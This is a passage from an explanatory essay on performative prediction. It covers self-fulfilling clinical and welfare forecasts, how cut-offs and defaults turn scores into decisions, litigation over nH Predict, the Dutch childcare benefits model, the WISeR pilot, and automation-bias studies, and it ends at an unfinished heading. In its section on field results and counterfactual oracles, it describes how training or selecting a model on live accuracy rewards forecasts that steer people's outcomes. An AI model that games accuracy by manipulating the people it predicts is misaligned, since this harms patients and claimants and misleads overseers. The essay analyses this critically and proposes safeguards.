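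When no fixed point exists, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could publish the number that comes closest to meeting the condition. In whole percentages that number is 50%, which misses by 30 points, while 49% misses by 31. But a patient with a forecast of 50% goes untreated and has a 20% chance of survival, while a patient with a forecast of 49% is treated and has an 80% chance. A rule that considers only consistency would therefore choose 50%, and 60 more of every 100 such patients would die than with a forecast of 49%.

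Economists studied this problem long before machine learning. According to Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon and, independently, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used fixed-point theorems to prove that forecasts can influence outcomes and still match them on average. Perdomo shows that a forecaster who may choose randomly between numbers can always achieve a version of this, however abruptly people react, and that algorithms can find such forecasts efficiently.

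The result doesn't solve the warning score's problem. If the scaffold tossed a coin to choose between publishing 49% and 51%, the doctors would treat half of these patients, half would survive, and the average forecast would match the average outcome. But the coin toss would determine who got the treatment, and the forecast would give almost no information about who was going to live. Perdomo makes the same criticism of his own guarantee, proving that a forecast can pass demanding tests of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

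### Choosing between correct forecasts

For the patient in the middle column, predictions of 20% and 80% are both correct and have the same expected squared error, 0.16, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Whoever or whatever picks the number therefore decides whether she gets the treatment.

Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold, rather than the Predictor, choose which number to publish. The Predictor can predict what would follow from publishing each number, and those predictions are well defined even when there are several fixed points or none. The scaffold then selects the number by "explicit, audited criteria". The criteria they accept include the training error, calibration on the fixed dataset (whether events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time), results on standard tests, how close a number comes to meeting the consistency condition, and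 the Predictor's own estimates of harm.

Both numbers come from the same Predictor, so its training error, calibration and test results can't distinguish them, and both meet the consistency condition exactly. Only the estimate of harm distinguishes them, and it depends on what the designers specified as harm. If they specified death, the scaffold publishes 80% and the patient gets treated.

That seems right for one patient. But a ward might have ten such patients and enough of the treatment for five. If the scaffold published 80% for all ten, five would still go untreated and the forecasts would be wrong. If it instead published 80% for five patients and 20% for the rest, all ten forecasts would be correct. The scaffold would have rationed the treatment, though each doctor would have seen what looked like an ordinary prognosis.

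The guardrail wouldn't reliably catch a bad choice of forecast, because it counts only the risk that an answer adds compared with giving no answer. If doctors would treat the patient without a forecast, a guardrail set at 0.5 would block the 20% forecast. If they would leave her untreated, the 20% forecast would pass, even though publishing the 80% forecast would probably have saved her.

An explicit rule is still better than a preference hidden in a trained network, because a hospital can read the rule and object to it. An audit can establish that the scaffold followed the rule, but someone with the authority to ration treatment must have adopted it. The scaffold also needs accurate information about how the staff react. If the doctors treat everyone, 20% is not a fixed point, and a system that modeled their reaction incorrectly could publish a false prediction.

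### Accurate models that harm patients

The scores that hospitals use today are mostly simpler and don't search for fixed points. Instead, their forecasts depend on how doctors treated patients in the past. If doctors used to treat every patient of a certain kind, a model fitted to their records predicts 80%, and if they treated none, it predicts 20%. Under the first reaction, either forecast is then self-fulfilling.

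Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a model can harm patients and still look accurate afterwards. They kept the setting simple, with two groups of patients, one treatment, and an outcome that is either good or bad. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat everyone or no one. Once they have the model, they treat only patients whose forecast is above a threshold.

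They measure accuracy by the AUC, a common score for how well a model ranks patients. When the outcome is survival, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Their main example is hypothetical but uses realistic medical assumptions. Because palliative radiotherapy has side effects, a cancer centre decides to give it only to the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse predictions, so they no longer receive it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats patients who don't benefit instead of those who would.

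In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 60% chance of surviving six months with or without radiotherapy. The others have a 40% chance with it and 20% without. While the centre treats everyone, the AUC is 0.60. When it stops treating the second group, ten more patients in every hundred die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.71 because the patients the model ranked lowest now do even worse.

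A falling AUC isn't a reliable alarm either. In this simple setting, whether a change in AUC is good or bad news depends on whom the doctors treated before and whom they treat now, as van Amsterdam and colleagues set out:

| Doctors now treat | Doctors used to treat | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
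| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The top row resembles a ward where staff start rescuing patients because of a deterioration score. If the rescues work, high-risk patients do better, the two groups become harder to tell apart, and the AUC drops. A hospital that then withdrew the score for poor accuracy would lose a tool that saves lives. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that an illness is sometimes predicted in time so that it can be prevented.

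Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model was calibrated on the old data and is still calibrated after deployment, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. So a useful model must lose some calibration. In the radiotherapy example, the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and their survival is now 20%. That gap would at least show that something had happened. But if a hospital responded by retraining the model, the new model would correctly predict 20%, and its accuracy reports would no longer show the sign of harm.

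The study contains theory and simulations but no patient data, so it can't show how often this happens. In the simulations, harmful models with a stable or rising AUC appeared at moderate treatment effects, and for some the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The example does reflect a real practice, since doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer specifically to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook. Real wards also treat some patients and not others before they adopt any model, and the proofs don't cover that case.

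### Records that follow the forecast

A further problem for public agencies is that their forecasts can change what gets recorded as well as what happens. Perdomo and colleagues mention predictive policing as an example of performativity but don't study it. They note that forecasts of where crime will occur influence where police go, and patrols may deter crime. A small calculation shows how such a loop can run in opposite directions.

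Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a week. Residents report 30% of them, and a patrol discovers another 20% in whichever district it visits. The police send their one patrol to the district with more recorded crime. In the first week, district A happens to have one more report, so the patrol goes there. The police then record 50 offences in A and 30 in B. The software forecasts more recorded crime in A, and the forecast is right every week because the patrol keeps returning there, even though both districts have the same amount of crime.

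Now suppose that patrols also deter crime, halving the number of offences wherever they go. District A then has 50 offences, of which the police record 25, compared with 30 recorded in B. The patrol has made the forecast that sent it to A wrong, and next week it moves to B. Real patrols probably both deter offences and discover them. If the two effects roughly cancel, the districts would have similar records, and neither effect would be visible. An agency could stop forecasts from confirming themselves by leaving out offences that only patrols discovered. To measure deterrence, it would still need surveys of residents or some weeks of patrols sent at random.

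The recording problem also affects the fraud score, which cannot change whether a claimant has already hidden earnings but does influence which claims the office investigates. The office can prove fraud only where it investigates, so a group with high scores will supply most of the proven cases on which the vendor trains the next version, even if other groups cheat just as often. Claimants may also learn which answers on the form raise suspicion and change them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, counts this kind of adjustment as performative prediction too.

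### How field results reward steering

None of these loops requires a model with goals. In the employment office, each round of retraining only fits the model to the latest records, and the forecasts drift to 63.3% and 36.7% because caseworkers react to them. This kind of retraining can lock in a bad outcome, but it doesn't search for models that influence people more effectively.

Choosing between versions of a model by their results rewards predictions that help bring about the outcomes they predict. Suppose the office's vendor tries the stable model in some branches and the 70%/30% model in others, then keeps the one with the smaller squared error. With enough cases, it will keep the model that exaggerates. That model is more accurate partly because it worsens some people's prospects, even though the vendor selected only for accuracy.

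The same contest could be deadly in a hospital. The doctors in the earlier example treat only patients with a forecast of at least 50%. If survival without treatment is 10% instead of 20%, a version of the model that publishes 10% and a version that publishes 80% are both correct. The first has an expected squared error of 0.09 and the second 0.16. A hospital that kept the more accurate version would keep the one under which 90% of patients die, because deaths that are nearly certain are easier to predict than the results of a treatment that sometimes fails.

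Perdomo and colleagues point out that any performative prediction problem can be recast as reinforcement learning. The published forecast is the action, and the reward is its accuracy, which depends partly on the forecast's own effects. A developer who trains directly on live accuracy is therefore training the model to act on people, however the product is described. Consequence invariance rules this out within a training run.

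Later training runs are harder to oversee because their data may include outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. If the records include the published forecast and the treatment that followed, the new model may be able to separate the effects of the disease from those of the doctors' reaction to the forecast. If they contain only the patient's condition and the outcome, the model may attribute deaths to the condition alone.

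Selection can also come from outside the developer. Suppose several vendors all obey the rule and never train on the consequences of their predictions, but hospitals renew the contract of whichever product was most accurate on their own wards. After several years, the surviving products would be the ones whose forecasts had made patients most predictable, even though no vendor had broken the rule. A hospital that wants consequence-invariant advice therefore has to change its purchasing process in addition to choosing different software.

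### Forecasting what would happen unread

One remedy is to change the question. A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In the notation above, it reports

Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = no prediction)).

The published number no longer appears on the right-hand side, so there is nothing to solve and no fixed point to choose. Developers train such a system by hiding some of its answers and scoring it only on those. Nobody reads the hidden answers, so a manipulative answer can't earn a better score by influencing a reader. Bengio and colleagues say they were inspired by a related idea, "counter-factual disconnection", though their own design relies on training from a fixed dataset.

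For warnings, it is often right to ask what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. Hospital staff want to know which patients will deteriorate if nobody intervenes, and health officials want to know how far an epidemic would spread without new measures. The answer is less useful to a patient who asks whether she will live, because it assumes that her doctors never saw the prediction.

The oracle's forecast also depends on what people would do without it. For the doctors from the table, the oracle reports 80% if they would treat the patient by default and 20% if they wouldn't. If they then read the 20% as a reason not to treat, they follow their default without learning whether the treatment works. The no-forecast baseline also becomes harder to maintain as a tool spreads. After ten years with a deterioration score, few nurses may still have the skill to work without it, and the forecasts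 they see for other patients can still change how they care for one whose forecast is hidden.

### Forecasting under a named treatment

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under each treatment. The patient's doctors would see "80% with treatment, 20% without". This avoids most of the fixed-point problem, because the forecast affects whether she gets the treatment but has little effect on how well the treatment works. At the cancer centre, the mistake in the policy would be obvious, because the screen would show 60% either way for slow-growing tumours, but 40% with treatment and 20% without for fast-growing ones.

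An employment office could do the same by forecasting each person's chance of finding a job with and without a training course. A caseworker could then see whom the course would help, rather than just who is likely to find work anyway, which is all she could learn from a single forecast.

The difficulty is getting evidence for these forecasts. If the cancer centre had always treated everyone, its records would contain no untreated patients, and no amount of computing could produce the 20% figure from them. Where doctors treated some patients and not others, they usually had reasons, so the untreated patients may have been sicker or frailer in ways that nobody recorded. The forecasts then need a randomised trial or strong assumptions about why doctors chose as they did. A forecast can also affect the treatment itself, for example if staff who read "20% without treatment" try harder to treat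 that patient promptly.

### Withholding forecasts at random

Trials can also test the tool as a whole. Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard a cluster-randomised trial as the best evidence that deploying a model is safe. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or other caregivers get access to the forecasts, then compare how the two groups' patients fare. This shows whether patients are better off, which measuring accuracy can't show, and it avoids mistaking a general improvement in care for an effect of the software.

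Hospitals could instead hide the forecast for individual patients chosen at random. This would supply the cases with unread forecasts that a counterfactual oracle needs, and could continue for years after a trial ended. But a doctor who sees the score for most of her patients will soon guess it for the others, which makes the tool look less influential than it is. Randomising whole wards reduces this problem but requires more patients.

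Both methods work poorly for small groups. If a hospital hid 5% of forecasts among 10,000 patients and about half survived, it could measure the tool's effect on survival to within about 4.5 percentage points. For a group of 500 of those patients, with 25 hidden forecasts, the margin would be about 20 points. The tool could seriously harm such a group for a long time before the comparison showed it. A national epidemic forecast can't have a control group, because there is only one country to show it to.

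Hiding a useful warning may also lead to a patient's death. Doing so is easiest to justify when a tool is new and nobody knows whether it helps, and becomes harder to justify as evidence of benefit builds up. Hospitals can at least compare versions of the software before launch, while it runs silently and no doctor sees its output. This is safer than comparing them after launch, because predictions that staff never see can't become accurate by changing what staff do.

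## How a score turns into a decision

Even a forecast that somebody reads may change very little until an organisation attaches an action to it. In the benefits office, the model reports only a probability of fraud. Files above a cut-off are flagged and put in a queue. If the caseworker does nothing, a rule determines whether the claimant keeps or loses the money. The vendor or the office chooses the cut-off, the flag, the queue and the rule, often without recording these choices as decisions.

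### Setting the cut-off

Choosing a cut-off means weighing two mistakes. If the office acts against an honest claim, it raises a false alarm, at a cost C_FP (for "false positive"). If it leaves a fraudulent claim alone, it misses one, at a cost C_FN (for "false negative"). When the probability of fraud is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is at least as good when the first amount is no larger than the second, which rearranges to

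p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose a claim has p = 0.3. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 and the office should act. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the cut-off is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and the office should leave the claim alone. The forecast is the same in both cases, so the policy judgment is in the cut-off. By the same formula, a hospital that pages its response team at 20% is implicitly treating a missed deterioration as four times as bad as an unnecessary page.

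The cut-off also depends on whose costs the office counts. Suppose a missed fraud costs the office €2,000, and a false alarm costs it €50 in staff time. If the office counts only its own costs, it should act when the probability of fraud is above 2.4%. But a wrongly refused claimant may lose €3,000 in rent arrears and debt charges. If the office counts that loss too, the cut-off rises to 60%.

The formula works only if the probability is right and acting on a true case prevents the harm of missing it. Paging a clinician about a patient with a 90% risk of deterioration doesn't help her if no treatment can. One score may also be used for several actions that need different cut-offs. A score of 30% probably justifies asking a claimant for a payslip, but it doesn't justify stopping their rent money.

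Many offices sort files by score and work down the list until staff run out of time, rather than choosing a cut-off. If an office can check 200 claims a week for fraud and the 200th has a score of 0.6, it is in effect treating a false alarm as one and a half times as bad as a miss (0.6/0.4). If half the staff leave and the 100th claim has a score of 0.75, the implied ratio doubles to three (0.75/0.25), even though nobody has reconsidered how bad each error is.

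### Defaults and the price of objecting

People can intervene at every step between the score and the consequence, but the price differs. In the invented benefits office it might look like this:

| Step | Who could intervene | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports 30% | An auditor, by finding an error in the data or model | Weeks of work and access to the vendor's records |
| The office flags every file above 10% | A manager, by raising the cut-off | Blame for any fraud that gets through |
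| The file waits in a queue | A caseworker, by reading all of it | Half an hour, when the schedule allows six minutes |
| Payment stops on Friday by default | The caseworker, by objecting | A written justification, which agreeing doesn't require |
| The claimant loses the money | The claimant, by appealing | Forms, evidence and perhaps months without income |

Reading one file carefully takes the time allotted to five. A caseworker must also explain any objection to stopping a payment, but she can let it stop by doing nothing. If the default were reversed, so that payment continued unless she wrote a justification for stopping it, many outcomes would probably change even with the same model and cut-off.

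Defaults can have large effects even when no model is involved. Under prior authorisation, an insurer pays for a treatment only if it has approved it in advance. Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024), in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, studied such rules in the drug plans of Medicare, the US federal health insurance mainly for older people. They used Medicare's random assignment of some people to plans. Requiring authorisation cut the use of a drug by 26.9%. Of the patients the rule kept off a drug, half got a related one and half got nothing. Removing the rules would raise drug spending by $96 per person per year and save $10 in paperwork. Whether removing them is worthwhile depends on how much the missing drugs would have helped. Counting refusals wouldn't settle this, since some doctors may never apply for approval.

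### nH Predict and the length of a stay

Many older Americans get their coverage from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. After a fall or an operation, a patient may need weeks in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer has to decide when to stop paying. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, has a tool called nH Predict that estimates how long this care will last. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, in the critical newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, the tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and returns a number of days.

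A forecast of how many days of care a patient will need can help a family plan for the patient's return home, but even a good forecast makes a poor limit on cover. If similar patients need between 10 and 24 days, evenly spread, then 17 is an excellent estimate of the average, but ending cover on day 17 would cut off about half of them too early.

Patients and their families allege in a class action that UnitedHealth used the estimates in roughly that way. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to the newsletter, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

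The health news outlet STAT reported that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. HEALTH CARE un-covered dates the alleged target to 2023 and adds that employees who missed it risked discipline. One per cent of 17 days is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left no room for clinical judgement. If it applied to an average, an employee could still grant one patient a longer stay, but would have to offset it with a shorter one elsewhere. Either way, the target would discourage employees from disagreeing with the forecast.

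UnitedHealth rejects this account. A company spokesperson quoted in the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial* described the tool as a guide that helps inform providers and families about the care a patient may need. According to the company, staff base coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

The plaintiffs' best-known figure, a 90% error rate, is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody has checked the other 99,800 denials, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Reversals were also only slightly more common for requests that naviHealth had processed. The newsletter cites federal investigators who found that about 95% of appealed denials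 of skilled nursing stays ended in approval, compared with 97% for naviHealth's requests.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This is evidence that something changed, but not that the forecast caused it, because UnitedHealth brought in a company, naviHealth, as well as a tool, nH Predict. The Senate figure also covers all types of care after a hospital stay, but according to evidence before the court, naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict in rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals.

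The surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith that goes with it. UnitedHealth said in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs say an algorithm made them. In March 2026 the court left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions. It ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's purpose, the savings the company expected, and the evaluation and discipline of the staff who recommend how long care should last, but not the tool's source code or data. That seems the right priority for deciding whether a forecast had become a decision, because a target set for staff would not appear in the code.

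The case was still far from a verdict in the summer. In May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the timetable for evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. By August, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the parties were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the rule that bars court challenges to officially filed prices.

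### The Dutch childcare benefits model

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority can reclaim it later. Official investigations found that from 2013 the authority used a risk-classification model to score applications for the likelihood of an error or fraud. The model was trained on earlier applications, and its inputs included household income and whether the applicant was a Dutch national. An official manually checked the applications with the highest scores.

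Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. An official could look for mistakes in the file but could not tell whether a suspicious invoice or a foreign passport had raised the score. Because she knew only that the score was high, she had a reason to keep looking until she found something.

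For years the tax authority followed an all-or-nothing rule that could ruin families. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could oblige a family to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court upheld that reading of the law until 2019. A low cut-off would have been defensible if a high score had only led to a phone call about the missing signature. But because it could lead to full repayment, a mistaken suspicion did far more harm, and the cut-off should have been much higher.

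The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee found violations of basic principles of the rule of law and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

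The model helped determine which families officials examined, and it did so partly by nationality. Many families, however, came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childminding agency and treated its customers as a group. The all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families even if officials had picked them by lottery.

### WISeR and the reviewer's share of the savings

The all-or-nothing rule made mistakes expensive for families. A US pilot that began in January 2026 raises a different concern, because the companies that review claims earn more when Medicare pays for less. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), extends prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, which has seldom required it. In six states, it covers more than a dozen procedures, including spinal steroid injections and electrical nerve stimulators. Private technology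 companies review the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, encourages them to use AI.

Under the official design, software can approve a request on its own but can't refuse one on its own. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets a goal of automatic approval wherever possible and requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. Doctors may resubmit a request as often as they like, and they and their patients can appeal a denied claim. A doctor may skip the request and carry out the procedure, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

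The contractors that process Medicare claims still formally approve or deny them, but they must follow the company's determination. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), from Congress's audit office (GAO), therefore concludes that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The companies use both clinicians and software, so this transfer doesn't establish that the software makes the decisions. GAO called the eventual effect on coverage unclear, and the companies have published little about how their systems work.

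The companies receive a percentage of the savings from their reviews, while CMS pays the ordinary contractors for the cost of reviewing. CMS audits the companies, can expel those that are often wrong, and doesn't pay for a refusal that a patient overturns on appeal. But EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, found that low quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5–10%. Suppose a company would earn $1 million from justified refusals and another $200,000 by also refusing valid requests, because few patients appeal. After a 10% penalty, it would still have $1.08 million. Nobody has shown that a company reasoned this way, but under the payment rules, patients bear most of the harm from a wrongful refusal.

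EFF's records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. Those numbers could reflect unjustified requests, poor paperwork or bad reviewing. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes a letter in which CMS told Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions". Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that patients lost necessary care.

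A patient in pain who is waiting for an answer goes without the injection, just as a refused patient does, so delays acted as a default refusal that nobody had chosen. The companies had three days to respond, but in February the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases awaiting a letter, some for 23 days. Senator Cantwell's office, which opposes the pilot, published figures from the University of Washington's medical system showing average waits of 15 to 20 days. In Ohio, the contractor told CMS before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. Under the same coverage rules, unfinished software could therefore lead to automatic approval in one state and an indefinite wait in another.

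The pilot has reduced treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises research by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Over the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell 15.0% and the other listed services fell 19.5%, relative to the levels expected from that comparison. The researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The fall also isn't evidence about AI's effect in particular, since Brot and colleagues found a larger drop from ordinary authorisation rules for drugs. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal, and in November the pilot was still running.

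### The case against predictive optimisation

Some researchers think careful cut-offs and better defaults can't fix most decisions of this kind. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticise systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about them based on that prediction. They found 47 real applications, chose the eight most consequential and checked them against seven objections from earlier research.

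Several of the objections fit nH Predict closely. An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, because knowing how long similar patients stayed doesn't tell an insurer what will happen if it sends this patient home. The recorded outcome may not be the one that matters, since the days a patient spent in a facility may not match the days they needed. The people in the training data may differ from those the tool now scores, and much of what happens to an individual can't be predicted from any data. Errors may affect some groups more than others, and adjusting the algorithm may not remove the causes. People may also change their behaviour to suit the score.

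The seventh objection is that organisations buy these systems to save staff time, but a fair chance to contest a decision requires staff who can reconsider it. An insurer that gave every patient a prompt and thorough review would lose much of the saving. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer can justify how it avoids the flaws. The version they published in 2024 argues that such a system fails "on its own terms", judged by the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise.

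The definition leaves out some systems that cause problems. WISeR's reviewers check requests against existing coverage rules, and the Dutch model looked for errors already present in an application, so neither clearly predicts anyone's future. The objections about groups and appeals still apply to both.

Defenders of prediction reply that deciding without a score may be worse, because a judge or caseworker still has to guess about the future, using a cut-off that nobody can inspect and that may vary between colleagues. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied bail decisions in New York City and estimated that ranking defendants by predicted risk could reduce crime without jailing more people. But the researchers could observe only what released defendants did, so they had to estimate how the others would have behaved. Their result also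 assumes that decisions follow the ranking, and judges who are shown a score might not follow it.

A fair test would therefore compare the whole process with and without the score, including the cut-off, the default and the appeals. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), who include all four critics, make a related case for studying deployed prediction systems as interventions. Without a score, a benefits office could still use methods other than unaided judgement, such as checking claims at random or asking every claimant for the same type of payslip.

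So the dispute is largely about who must supply the evidence. It is reasonable to require it from the developer when a mistake takes away someone's care or income and only an appeal can undo it. But the hospital's deterioration score also predicts an individual's future and triggers a decision, so the critics' presumption seems to cover it too. A false alarm from that score takes up ten minutes of a doctor's time, while a hospital that waited for a full justification might lose patients whom an imperfect warning would have saved.

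## How often clinicians and officials overrule the advice

A score with a sensible cut-off and a fair default can still do harm if its users stop checking it, and is useless if they ignore it. Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. It leads to errors of omission, as when a nurse misses a deteriorating patient because the software raised no alarm, and errors of commission, as when a doctor orders a needless biopsy because the software recommended one. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are.

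*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that much of the research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists, while research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts of what people will do. If the same pattern held in practice, radiologists would defer to the advice too much and judges too little. The evidence fits this only loosely, with large exceptions in both diagnosis and forecasting.

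### Deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can measure the effect of advice by deliberately giving people some wrong advice. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings they saw came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, calls the result the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

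A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, used brain scans. Nine readers examined the same 20 scans with and without AI markings, some of which labelled a harmless variation in an artery as an aneurysm. Both studies grouped the readers by experience:

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, with a right and a wrong suggestion | Harmless scans rated unremarkable, without AI and with a false AI finding |
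|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% and 19.8% | 63.3% and 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% and 24.8% | 60.0% and 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% and 45.5% | 63.3% and 63.3% |

For the least experienced readers, the advice effect was about 60 percentage points on mammograms and 40 on brain scans. The effect was smaller for more experienced readers in both studies, but it was still 37 points for the most experienced mammogram readers. Experts reading brain scans showed no effect, though this could be partly luck because each group had only 30 readings. In the mammogram study, each radiologist saw right and wrong suggestions on different images, so differences in difficulty may account for some of the effect.

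Nearly a third of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, and a hospital would presumably withdraw a product that performed so badly. The high error rate could distort the result in either direction. A radiologist who saw that many errors at work would probably grow suspicious, but one whose software had been right for months might stop looking for errors.

Language models give doctors reasons as well as answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had just completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received versions with errors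 that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

Both groups saw identical cases and only the advice differed, so the comparison isolates the effect of the advice. Physicians offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their leading diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, a difference of 18.3 points after adjustment. Those averages include three cases in which both groups were offered sound advice. If the groups did equally well on these, the flawed advice lowered the share of correct leading diagnoses by about 37 points in the cases it affected. The effect on physicians who read the advice may have been larger still, because consulting it was optional and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

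### Mistakes that doctors would have made anyway

A doctor may reach the same wrong diagnosis as the software without having followed it, because difficult cases mislead both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, separated the two explanations by running the AI in every consultation but showing its suggestions in only some of them. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched its error in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) where they could see its suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) where they could not.

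Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, a reader would have concluded that physicians adopted more than half of the AI's mistakes. The estimated effect of the advice is only 16.5 points, and the sample was too small to rule out zero. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot, requires the same caution. Its participants, mostly nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones and overrode the rest. The accepted half includes any choices participants would have made unaided.

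Rates of harm can also look small because the software is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. Only 12 of the 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%, met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. But the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so harm occurred in 10% of the readings where it was wrong. A more accurate model would lower the 0.2% even if pathologists deferred to it exactly as before.

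Researchers can also isolate the influence of advice by recording what people think before they see it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. This measures how seeing the advice changed a physician's decision, but the study didn't give different physicians different advice on the same case.

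The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. They adopted the model's answer in 64.3% of cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own in 64.6% of cases where they had been right and the model was wrong. They were far less likely to keep a correct answer when they thought a cited source supported the model's mistake.

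These physicians accepted good advice about twice as often as they gave way to bad advice. The planted errors in the Pakistani trial had a large effect, but the two results are hard to compare because Qazi and colleagues wrote errors meant to be clinically serious, whereas Chanda and colleagues used mistakes their model made on its own.

### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

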